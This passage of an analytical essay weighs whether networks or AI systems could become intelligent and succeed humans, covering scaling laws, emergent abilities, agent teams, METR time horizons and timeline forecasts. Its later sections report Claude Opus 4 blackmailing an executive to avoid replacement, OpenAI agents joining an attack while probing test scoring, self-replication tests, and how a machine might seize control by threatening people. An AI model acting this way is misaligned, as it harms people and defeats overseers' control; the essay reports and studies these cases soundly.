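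| Years ahead | With 5 years of data | With 20 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| 40 | 17 | 5.2 |

If costs fall by about 10% a year, a forecast based on twenty years of data that is off by a factor of 2.6 after another twenty years is about nine years early or late in predicting when a given price will be reached. In real data, one year's shock also tends to carry over into the next, which widens the forecast ranges further. When Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, their hindcasts for 53 technologies had errors about as large as the model predicts.

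So forecasters can extrapolate a trend and also give a realistic estimate of how far off they may be. But the 53 technologies were those in the database whose costs had clearly improved, and technologies that never took off are less likely to have a long record of prices. The results are therefore much better evidence of how well an established trend continues than of whether a new technology will establish one.

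Later tests have mostly favoured extrapolation over expert judgement. In 2021 Jing Meng and colleagues compared past forecasts for six energy technologies with costs in 2019. The ranges forecast using Moore's and Wright's laws contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, though both methods underestimated progress for almost every technology. In 2022 Rupert Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections of solar costs for the 2010s. The projections had costs falling by 2.6% a year on average, and none by more than 6%, but costs actually fell by 15% a year. People who expected the trend to fade were much further off than someone who had simply extended it, which is evidence against dismissing exponential curves.

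### Which curves to trust

A long record helps, but it does not guarantee a correct forecast. The traffic claim projected the growth of two exceptional years over the next four, which is risky by the formula for the error. Von Foerster and his students had two thousand years of data and looked only 68 years ahead, but their forecast still failed.

The solar forecasts succeeded partly because the price had room to fall and customers bought more as it fell. Farmer and Lafond's model sets no limit on how far a trend can go, so its forecasts are only as good as the assumption that the trend has room to continue. Applied to Kinnon's user figures, the model would have given a range centred on about 13 billion users for the end of 2025, because the calculation doesn't take into account that there are only 8 billion people.

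Odlyzko tested growth curves by calculating what else would have to be true if they continued. A few minutes of such arithmetic would have revealed the problem with forecasts that implied an infinite population in 2026 or thousands of computers per person in 2040. At present rates, spending on AI chips would exceed the world's economic output in less than six years. Another year or two of such growth is not impossible by this test, but the record of 3.3-fold annual growth goes back only to 2022, so from about 2030 an error in the estimated trend would matter more than all the random shocks up to then.

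## Size and ability in AI systems

A supporter of the threshold claim could count the connections inside AI systems instead of people, devices or chips. Programs such as ChatGPT run on artificial neural networks, which developers have been making larger for years. Each connection in these networks has a strength, which the program stores as an adjustable number called a *parameter*. On this version of the argument, a machine will have a mind like ours once it has as many parameters as the brain has synapses, roughly 10^14.

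### Parameters and synapses

Comparing parameters with synapses is much better than Kinnon's comparison of users with neurons, because both do similar jobs and change through learning, but it is still rough. In 2015 Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated that synapses in a rat's hippocampus have about 26 distinguishable sizes, enough to store 4.7 bits of information each. Developers commonly use 8 or 16 bits for a parameter, so a parameter may hold more information than a synapse. But a synapse's response also depends on timing and chemistry, which a single number leaves out.

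For a while the two counts seemed to be converging quickly. OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3, about fifteen months later, had 175 billion. Another twenty months of such growth would have produced a model with 100 trillion parameters in early 2022. In 2021 Andrew Feldman, head of the chip company Cerebras, told *Wired* that GPT-4 would have about that many. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, dismissed the rumour in early 2023.

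In something like a test of size alone, Zixuan Ma and colleagues reported in 2022 that their software, BaGuaLu, could train models with up to 174 trillion parameters on a Chinese supercomputer. They wanted to show that the machine could handle a network larger than the brain by this count, but they did not report that such a network could do anything a smaller one could not.

### What a larger model gains

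The best argument for counting an AI model's parameters is that researchers have measured how models improve as the number of parameters grows. Nobody has measured an ability of the Internet as a whole that improves with the number of users.

A language model predicts the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Its *loss* measures how badly it predicts. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^−2, or 13.5%.

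Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. The loss fell smoothly as the models grew. Each doubling of the parameter count multiplied the loss by about 0.95, as long as there was enough training data. A formula fitted to a trend like this is called a *scaling law*.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also reports that size mattered far more than shape. A model can have a few wide layers of artificial neurons or many narrow ones, and changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 hardly affected the loss if the number of parameters stayed the same. This is evidence against the view that only organisation matters. However, the models compared were all Transformers, the design behind most current language models, and training had organised their parameters. An untrained model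 that guesses at random among the 50,257 possible tokens has a loss of about ln(50,257), or 10.8, however many parameters it has. Training brought the larger models below 3.

For models with ample data, Kaplan and colleagues' formula is

**loss = (8.8 × 10^13 / *N*)^0.076**

where *N* is the number of parameters. Anyone looking for a threshold may notice that 8.8 × 10^13 is close to the brain's number of synapses. This is a coincidence. The fitted curve merely passes through a loss of 1 at that point, and Kaplan and colleagues warned that the number has no fundamental meaning, because it depends on how one divides text into tokens.

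Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used more than 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters, to fit a formula with a floor:

**loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28**

Here *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. *E*, estimated at 1.69, is the loss that even an ideal model would have, since nobody can predict text with certainty. The second term, with *A* = 406.4, is the extra loss from having too few parameters. The third, with *B* = 410.7, is the extra loss from training on too little text.

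| Parameters | Penalty for size, *A*/*N*^0.34 | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10^10 | 0.162 | 0.192 |
| 10^11 | 0.074 | 0.088 |
| 10^12 | 0.034 | 0.040 |
| 10^13 | 0.015 | 0.018 |
| 10^14 (the brain's synapses) | 0.007 | 0.008 |

Increasing a model from 10^11 to 10^12 parameters therefore lowers its loss by only about 0.04 if the data stay the same. For a model with a loss of 2, that raises the typical probability of the right token from 13.5% to 14.1%. The curve keeps getting flatter as parameters are added, with no sudden change at 10^14.

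Hoffmann and colleagues made a mistake in fitting these values. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours in a published graph and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and that rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the fit worse. Their version is

**loss = 1.82 + 482/*N*^0.348 + 2085/*D*^0.366**

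The correction matters most for the data term. The step from 10^11 to 10^12 parameters still lowers the loss by 0.04.

Neither version of the scaling law can safely be extended to the scale of the brain. A model with 10^14 parameters would be about 6,000 times larger than the largest that Hoffmann and colleagues used for their fit, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Hoffmann method predicts less well the further one extrapolates. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, going from 10^11 to 10^12 parameters would lower the loss by 0.27, nearly seven times as much as by Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. The two teams used different text, but the gap is a good reason to treat a scaling law as a local description, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, recommends. A surprise at 10^14 parameters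 remains possible, though nothing in the measured part of the curve suggests one.

### Four times smaller and better

Hoffmann and colleagues used their formula to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher, an earlier model from the same company, DeepMind, had four times as many parameters but learned from only 300 billion tokens, so the two took about the same amount of computing to train. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, it scored 67.5%, about seven points more than Gopher. It also beat a model from Microsoft and Nvidia with 530 billion parameters. Chinchilla was the smallest of the three models and still did best, so the number of parameters alone doesn't measure how close a model is to a mind.

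Developers had been following earlier advice from Kaplan and colleagues, who recommended using ten times as much computing to train a model 5.5 times larger on 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both about 3.2-fold. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the earlier advice to measurements from runs that had not finished training. It reports that GPT-3 and Gopher were trained on only one or two tokens per parameter, compared with twenty for Chinchilla. The newer advice has held up better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found it robust, even though the published formula was not.

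At twenty tokens per parameter, a model with 10^14 parameters would need 2 × 10^15 tokens of training text. That is nearly seven times the stock of public human-written text, which Epoch AI estimated in 2024 at about 300 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token, or 1.2 × 10^30 calculations for this model. The world's entire stock of AI chips in early 2026, running at full speed, would have needed two and a half years to do this. By the corrected formula, the model's loss would be only 0.05 lower than that of a model with 10^12 parameters and the same ratio of tokens to parameters.

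### Abilities that appear suddenly

A model's abilities can change abruptly even when its loss falls smoothly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. On some tests, models did no better than chance until they reached a certain scale, and then did far better. Wei and colleagues compared this to a phase transition, the same comparison Kinnon made for the awakening of the Internet.

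The examples given by Wei and colleagues resemble small-scale versions of the threshold claim, but the threshold varies between model families. In simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, the GPT-3 family improved sharply at 13 billion parameters and Google's LaMDA family at 68 billion. Wei and colleagues did not claim that any ability requires a specific scale.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of the jumps come from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, the model gets each one right with probability *p*, and it scores a point only if all ten are right. Its chance of scoring is *p*^10:

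| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

When a test gives no partial credit, steady progress on single tokens looks like a long period of failure followed by a leap. When Schaeffer and his co-authors gave partial credit, GPT-3's arithmetic scores improved smoothly. They also found that over 92% of the claimed jumps in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit. This is a strong explanation of why the jumps surprised people, but the jumps still matter because a calculation with one wrong digit is usually useless.

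All-or-nothing scoring does not explain every case of sudden improvement. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) describes a test that used scores with partial credit, including the probability that the model assigned to the correct choice. Performance on exam questions still began to improve only after the loss had fallen below a certain level. But a developer can lower the loss without enlarging the model. By the corrected formula for loss, a model with 32 billion parameters and Chinchilla's training data would match the loss of Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters.

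Later work has not settled the dispute or shown that the threshold is any closer to the size of the brain. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in miniature models, using continuous measures. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) criticises Wei and colleagues' definition because it depends on which models people build. If developers had built only large models, nobody would have known that smaller ones would lack an ability.

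*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey critical of Schaeffer's explanation, also covers sudden losses of ability. Developers often compress a model by storing each parameter less precisely. As precision falls, performance can hold steady at first and then collapse, even though the number of parameters stays the same.

### Larger models since GPT-3

Many recent models are *mixtures of experts*. They divide most of their parameters into groups and use only a few of them for each token. Such a model has two sizes, its total number of parameters and the number it uses for each token.

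| Model | Developer and year | Total parameters | Active for each token | Total as a share of 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI, 2020 | 175 billion | all | 0.2% |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind, 2022 | 70 billion | all | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta, 2024 | 405 billion | all | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 0.7% |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, 2026 | about 1.05 trillion | 49 billion | 1% |

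Mistral Large 4 has six times as many parameters as GPT-3, but it uses fewer than a third as many for each token. Its parameter count would have to double 6.6 times to reach 10^14, which would take about fifteen years at the average pace since GPT-3. Even that pace is doubtful, because Google's Switch Transformer, which Hoffmann and colleagues list at 1.7 trillion parameters, was already larger in 2021. The Switch Transformer was a research model trained to fill gaps in text, and it could not do most of what a current chatbot does.

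Meanwhile the best models have become much more capable. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into a single score. The top score was about 126 in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. It reached 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The rise is large and shows no sign of stopping. But the units are arbitrary, so a score a third higher does not mean that the best model is a third more intelligent.

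We cannot tell how much of the rise came from size, because OpenAI and other leading companies do not publish the sizes of their best models. These models may be far larger than the open ones, and they may have shrunk at times. In December 2024 Ege Erdil of Epoch estimated from prices and speeds that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters, many fewer than most people believed the original GPT-4 had. OpenAI has not confirmed his estimate.

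More training data and better algorithms have also improved AI systems. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens and Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months since 2012.

An AI system can become more capable without becoming larger. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it had made by training DeepSeek-V3 further with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for correct answers. Both models have 671 billion parameters, but R1 learned to reason at length before answering. It scored 79.8% on problems from a difficult American mathematics competition, compared with 39.2% for V3.

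Size still helps, and a model with only a million parameters could not have learned what R1 did. But current models write working programs and solve hard mathematical problems with at most about a hundredth as many parameters as the brain has synapses. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that GPT-4 held far more knowledge than any one person with far fewer connections, and suggested that its learning algorithm might be better than ours. If he is right, the brain's number of synapses is a poor guide to how many parameters a machine needs.

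### Networks of thinking nodes

Kinnon's nodes were people, who can think, unlike most of the devices that joined them. AI agents are a new kind of node. They are programs that use a language model to plan and carry out a task, for example by searching the Web or running code. Agents can exchange messages, so a network of them is the closest thing today to what Kinnon had in mind.

The philosopher Susan Schneider has updated the global brain for this period. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, argues in four steps:

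1. AI becomes "hyperintelligent", which includes both *superintelligent* systems, better than people at everything, and *savant* systems, which are far better at some things and worse at others.
2. At least one such system spreads across the Internet, links up with leading apps and search engines, and adapts as a whole.
3. People become nodes in it, sending it information and responding to what it sends back.
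4. People who are connected in this way are part of a global brain.

She thinks that today's language models are already savants and that social media users are already nodes. The second claim is uncertain. If it is not yet true, she expects it to become true within five to ten years of January 2025, when she finished the paper, so by about 2035.

Her argument doesn't depend on the number of nodes. In it, the intelligence comes from AI models that companies build, and market forces drive the companies to connect their services. This gives her an answer to the objection that nothing pushes the Internet to organise itself, but Kinnon can't use that answer. She also doesn't claim that the system would be conscious or include the whole Internet.

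Her conclusion is easier to reach than it sounds because she defines a global brain broadly. Such a brain may set its own goals, but it may also be "leashed", or controlled by a company or government. A sufficiently well-connected version of Google's services could qualify without having taken over from anyone. Her prediction is also hard to test, because she thinks that governments may run hidden systems and that even experts may be unable to tell where one system ends and another begins.

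Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind come closer to Kinnon's self-assembly in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do any task people routinely do. They argue that it might arise as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally intelligent, whereas most safety researchers assume that a company will build it as a single system.

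In one proposed example, a group of AI agents prepares a financial report. One agent finds the company's filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses the trends, and a fourth assigns the work and writes the summary. Together they can produce a report that none of them could produce alone. With enough agents of different kinds, and standard ways for them to find and pay each other, such a group might cover the whole range of human tasks. This could happen suddenly if somebody introduced a better program for distributing the work.

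Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the intelligence of such a collective may grow with the number of agents and how densely they interact, if there is enough computing power. This version of the mind premise is more plausible than Kinnon's because the agents have skills to combine. But they present it as a hypothesis about future networks, and they don't say how many agents it would take for general intelligence to appear. Large groups of agents can already act together without permission. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described this in its report on the July 2026 incident, in which hundreds of connected OpenAI agents took part in an attack.

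### Does adding agents help?

Experiments can show whether a group of agents is more capable than one agent. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In *independent* teams, the agents worked separately and a program combined their results. In *centralised* teams, a lead agent assigned and checked the work. In *decentralised* teams, the agents debated as equals, and *hybrid* teams had both a leader and direct discussion. The study tested 260 combinations of these arrangements with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. Teams and single agents had the same total budget for reasoning, so a team could not do better just by reasoning more.

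| Tasks | Success of one agent | Change with the best kind of team | Change with the worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Computer administration | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting objects in *Minecraft* | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative, so +81% means success rose from 35% to 63%. The average change across all tasks and kinds of team was −0.3%.

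Much of the difference comes from the tasks. Agents can study a company's filings, news and operations separately and then combine what they find, but crafting an object takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and finished. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and used up its budget on messages.

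Kim and colleagues found no clear effect of the number of agents after accounting for other factors. In a separate test, they varied the number from one to nine. Teams using Gemini 2.0 Flash, a weaker model, did best with seven agents and worse with more. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, centralised teams gained little from having more than five agents.

Coordination is the main cost. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula for the number of reasoning turns that a team of *n* agents takes:

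**turns = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724**

Under this formula, doubling a large team multiplies the number of turns by about 3.3, so on a fixed budget each turn has to be shorter. They conclude that agents have too little room to think in teams of more than three or four. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that the weaker model did best with seven agents.

They also report that extra agents tend to make results worse when a single agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This makes sense, since there is less left to gain, but the evidence for an exact cut-off is weak. Office work is an exception in their results, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when they allowed for having only six sets of tasks.

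The fixed budget is a fair way to isolate the effect of organisation, but new agents can add computing power to a growing network. In 2024 Junyou Li and colleagues gave the same question to many copies of a model and took the most common answer. Fifteen copies of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model did about as well on school mathematics as one copy of the 70-billion-parameter version.

Majority voting among AI agents does not always improve accuracy. If fifteen agents are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 79% of the time. If each is instead right 40% of the time, and all the agents that are wrong give the same answer, the majority is right only 21% of the time, which is worse than a single agent. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so extra votes add little.

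In 2024, Chen Qian and colleagues tested much larger networks, with more than a thousand agents, and found that the quality of the results followed a logistic curve. Kim and colleagues point out that later work found no universal pattern of this kind. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites several studies in which the gains from adding agents levelled off or turned into losses, and notes that few studies have measured team size, coordination costs and performance together.

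The title of that paper refers to a 1975 book by the software engineer Fred Brooks, who observed that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. One of his reasons was that every pair of people may need to consult each other. Metcalfe measured a network's value by counting the same pairs, which Brooks saw as a burden that grows faster than the number of people doing the work.

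## From an intelligent network to a successor

Suppose a network has become intelligent, whether its nodes are people, machines or AI agents. Kinnon's fourth premise is that it then takes over from us. But people might instead use it as a tool, or think together with it as parts of one system. Writers on the global brain often fail to keep these three outcomes separate.

### Tool, partner or replacement

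The outcomes differ in what would happen if people stopped taking part. A tool would sit idle because nobody would give it anything to do. A joint system would lose the abilities that needed both people and machines, while a replacement would carry on much as before.

Our dependence on the network does not by itself show which outcome we have. Kinnon saw this dependence as a half surrender, but we depend just as much on sewers and the electricity grid, which have not replaced us.

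Kelly expected chips and brains to form "a single sphere of intelligence". He wrote in 2008 that the One Machine "also includes us", since our brains program it, and that it would depend on our minds as we depend on its memory. Heylighen also expected a symbiosis between people and the network. A partly biological mind would not be the successor that Kinnon predicted.

However, machines that begin as our partners can end up replacing us. *Not Machines Plural, Machine Singular*, an essay on the website Edge, argues that intelligence grows with every added connection, so clever machines would make use of people instead of destroying them. Yet its author expects our distinctive contribution to "gradually fade". Something like this happened in chess. For some years after Deep Blue's victory, a person working with a program could beat a program alone. Today's programs are so strong that a human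 partner adds little or nothing. A machine has a reason to keep its human partners only while they contribute something it cannot get more easily elsewhere.

Moravec expected machines to replace us and welcomed the prospect. He called intelligent machines our "mind children" and thought they would inherit the future as ordinary children do. In his 1998 book, people at first live comfortably by taxing companies that robots run. Kinnon held that the new entity could be malignant, neutral or benign. Even a benign one would be a successor if it made the important decisions.

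### Digital information as a rival form of life

The most detailed argument that the digital world could displace living things comes from evolutionary biology. Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp (2016), in *Information in the Biosphere*, describe the history of life as a series of changes in how organisms store and copy information. DNA took over from RNA, single cells joined into bodies, and people developed language and writing. They think that digital information is the next step, because it has the features that evolution needs:

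- It copies itself almost without error each time someone downloads a file.
- It varies, as people and programs combine old material into new.
- It undergoes selection, since some messages spread to millions of people while many remain a single copy.
- It acts on the world through software, much as genes act through bodies. Software already sets prices, trades shares and helps to run power grids.

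They estimate that the world stored about 5 × 10^21 bytes in 2014 and that the amount was growing by 30–38% a year. All the DNA in all the cells on Earth holds about 1.3 × 10^37 bytes, at four base pairs to the byte. The time needed to catch up is

**years = ln(1.3 × 10^37 / 5 × 10^21) / ln(1 + yearly growth)**

At 38% a year this gives 110 years, the figure they report, and at 30% it gives 135. That puts the date between 2124 and 2149. They say in their abstract that digital information has already reached "a similar magnitude" to the information in living things, but by their own figures DNA holds more than 10^15 times as much. In a popular version, *Not so science fiction after all, the internet could out-evolve humanity* (2016), they put the Internet's storage at nearly 10^24 bytes, about 200 times the figure in the paper.

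Catching up would take 51 doublings, compared with the 2.7 that Kinnon needed. By then, the hard disks needed to store the data would weigh about six times as much as the Moon, if each held 20 terabytes and weighed 700 grams. DNA shows that much denser storage is possible, and engineers may find ways to achieve it, but the forecast assumes that they will keep increasing storage density for more than a century.

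The comparison is similar for rates of communication. *Planetary Scale Information Transmission in the Biosphere and Technosphere* (2023) estimates that living things transmit about a billion times as many bits per second as technology does, and that technology could catch up in about 90 years if its growth stayed exponential.

These totals probably have no bearing on succession. The DNA total includes the same genome for every cell that carries it, and the storage total includes every copy of a popular film. The largest known plant genome is also about 40 times as long as a human one, by Gillings and colleagues' figures, but that doesn't make the plant a likely successor to humans.

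Their argument from selection is better, since it concerns what digital information does. But people still do most of the selecting. A video spreads because viewers like it, just as wheat spread across the world because farmers planted it, and wheat has not displaced the farmers. Computer viruses are a closer parallel to wild organisms because they spread against people's wishes, but they need machines that people build and power.

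In the popular version, Gillings and colleagues claim that earlier transitions ended in the "enslavement of the old information carriers". Some bacteria, for example, became the power generators inside complex cells. That is a disturbing precedent, but most bacteria stayed outside those cells and still thrive some two billion years later. Gillings and colleagues conclude that the digital world might compete or cooperate with us, so their theory does not predict replacement.

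### What taking over would require

An intelligent machine would also need goals that lead it to take over, but survival need not be one of them. Gillings and colleagues point out that an AI might protect itself because it cannot finish its assigned task if someone switches it off.

There is some evidence that AI systems can act against people's wishes. In an experiment published in 2025 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Claude Opus 4 learned from a fictional company's emails that it was about to be replaced. It tried to blackmail an executive in 96% of runs, though the scenario left it few other options. METR judged that the OpenAI agents in the attack of July 2026 had mainly been trying to find out how their test was scored. In both cases the systems were pursuing short-term aims, and a lasting aim to replace people would be a much larger step.

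A successor would have to keep itself running too. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether AI models had the skills needed to copy themselves and survive outside their developers' control. The models could rent servers and write programs that spread by themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks and keep copies running reliably. Today's models are considerably more capable and would probably do better.

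People still control the energy supply that digital systems depend on. Gillings and colleagues concede that these systems cannot reproduce without energy, but answer that a starving animal cannot reproduce either. An animal finds its own food, however, whereas people run the power stations that supply computers. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, so people could disconnect them and keep most of the grid running, though this would do terrible damage to everything that relies on computers.

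Making new hardware without people is further off. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and each machine has more than 100,000 parts from suppliers around the world. Factories had about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, compared with a human workforce of roughly 3.5 billion. Most of those robots repeat a few movements and cannot repair each other.

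But a successor would not need all of this at the start. Kings ruled the people whose labour they depended on. A machine that could pay, persuade or threaten enough people could take control long before it could build a chip factory, and could then direct people to build one. Energy and hardware therefore limit machines' ability to do without us more than their ability to gain control.

### The length of task that AI can complete

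Many people who now expect a successor soon cite a chart from METR, and few reason from the size of the Internet. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page for the chart, defines a model's *time horizon* as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model can complete with a given reliability. A model with a 50% horizon of twelve hours succeeds half the time at tasks that take an expert twelve hours, however long the model takes.

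METR's horizon was 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

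METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. In January 2026 it put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. *METR time horizons*, a LessWrong post about that update, says that the horizon was growing tenfold a year, which means doubling every 3.6 months, the rate Faisal reports for November.

The recent values are very uncertain. To measure a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and it was running out of them. Lee points out that its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the recent rate. In May METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

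The November update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks. The lengths of some new tasks are estimates of how long people would take, which adds another source of error. The update also tested judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests for AI systems, and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

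Critics doubt that the horizon describes ordinary work even when METR measures it accurately. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that a program could score every task in the original set automatically, that none involved dealing with other agents, and that few penalized mistakes. He also thinks that the group of people whose times set the scale was too small and too unrepresentative.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally and finds much shorter horizons in that data. At 80% reliability, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend implied. The internal data is important evidence because real research includes vague goals and interruptions that tests leave out. But it may understate what the models can do if employees mostly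 give them short tasks.

### AI's part in AI research

The other trend could accelerate the first. If AI speeds up AI research, each new model helps researchers produce the next one sooner. Kurzweil's model of knowledge and computing power has the same feedback, applied here to a process that outsiders have begun to measure.

Anthropic rates how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. METR then spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and published its findings on 5 November. Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast on a combined index of tests since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Human researchers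 remained in control and used the models mainly as assistants.

METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause of the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

In informal polls, employees estimated that Anthropic's latest model made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. A twelvefold speedup on some tasks can also be consistent with a much smaller speedup overall. If AI made half of the work twelve times as fast but didn't speed up the other half, such as waiting for experiments to run, the work as a whole would go only about 1.8 times as fast.

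The estimate has several weaknesses:

- The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in general ability.
- Progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the later period look faster by comparison.
- Adding unreleased models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9, and the public cannot test those models.
- Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement.

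METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure from 1.3 to 3. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it "hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, so even METR's lower figure would match the top of his range.

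An earlier METR experiment gave a less impressive result. Volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and METR estimated that each further 1% gain in speed costs about $2,500 of human work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that six AI models worked on the same problem with up to $10,000 per run, enough to buy a gain of about 4% at the human rate. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved 1% and 1.5%. The project was already highly optimised and newer models may do better, but this is evidence that AI can help researchers a great deal and still be less cost-effective than they are at finding new improvements.

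### How far apart the forecasts are

The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*, is among the best-known forecasters of a near transition. Its November 2026 update relies more on the METR report than on any other source. The update, quoted by thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that all the group's forecasters think a *Superhuman AI Researcher*, able to take over AI research, will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

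Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and people with excellent forecasting records about artificial general intelligence. Its definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| Forecasters | Milestone | Date |
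|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI can take over AI research | probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | the same | median 2050, if before 2100 |

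The experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree such AI exists before 2100. Combined with their median date, that implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050. White-collar work and non-physical occupations are nearly the same, so different definitions cannot explain most of the gap of more than twenty years. However, the panel answered before METR's report on Anthropic, and some members may have changed their minds since.

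The AI Futures Project's own dates have also moved a lot. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) pushed the full automation of coding back by three to five years. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's best-known forecaster, had moved one of his medians forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. This was his date for when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than its AI ones. In November his colleague Eli Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but a date that moves by three years after one heavily redacted report is not yet stable.

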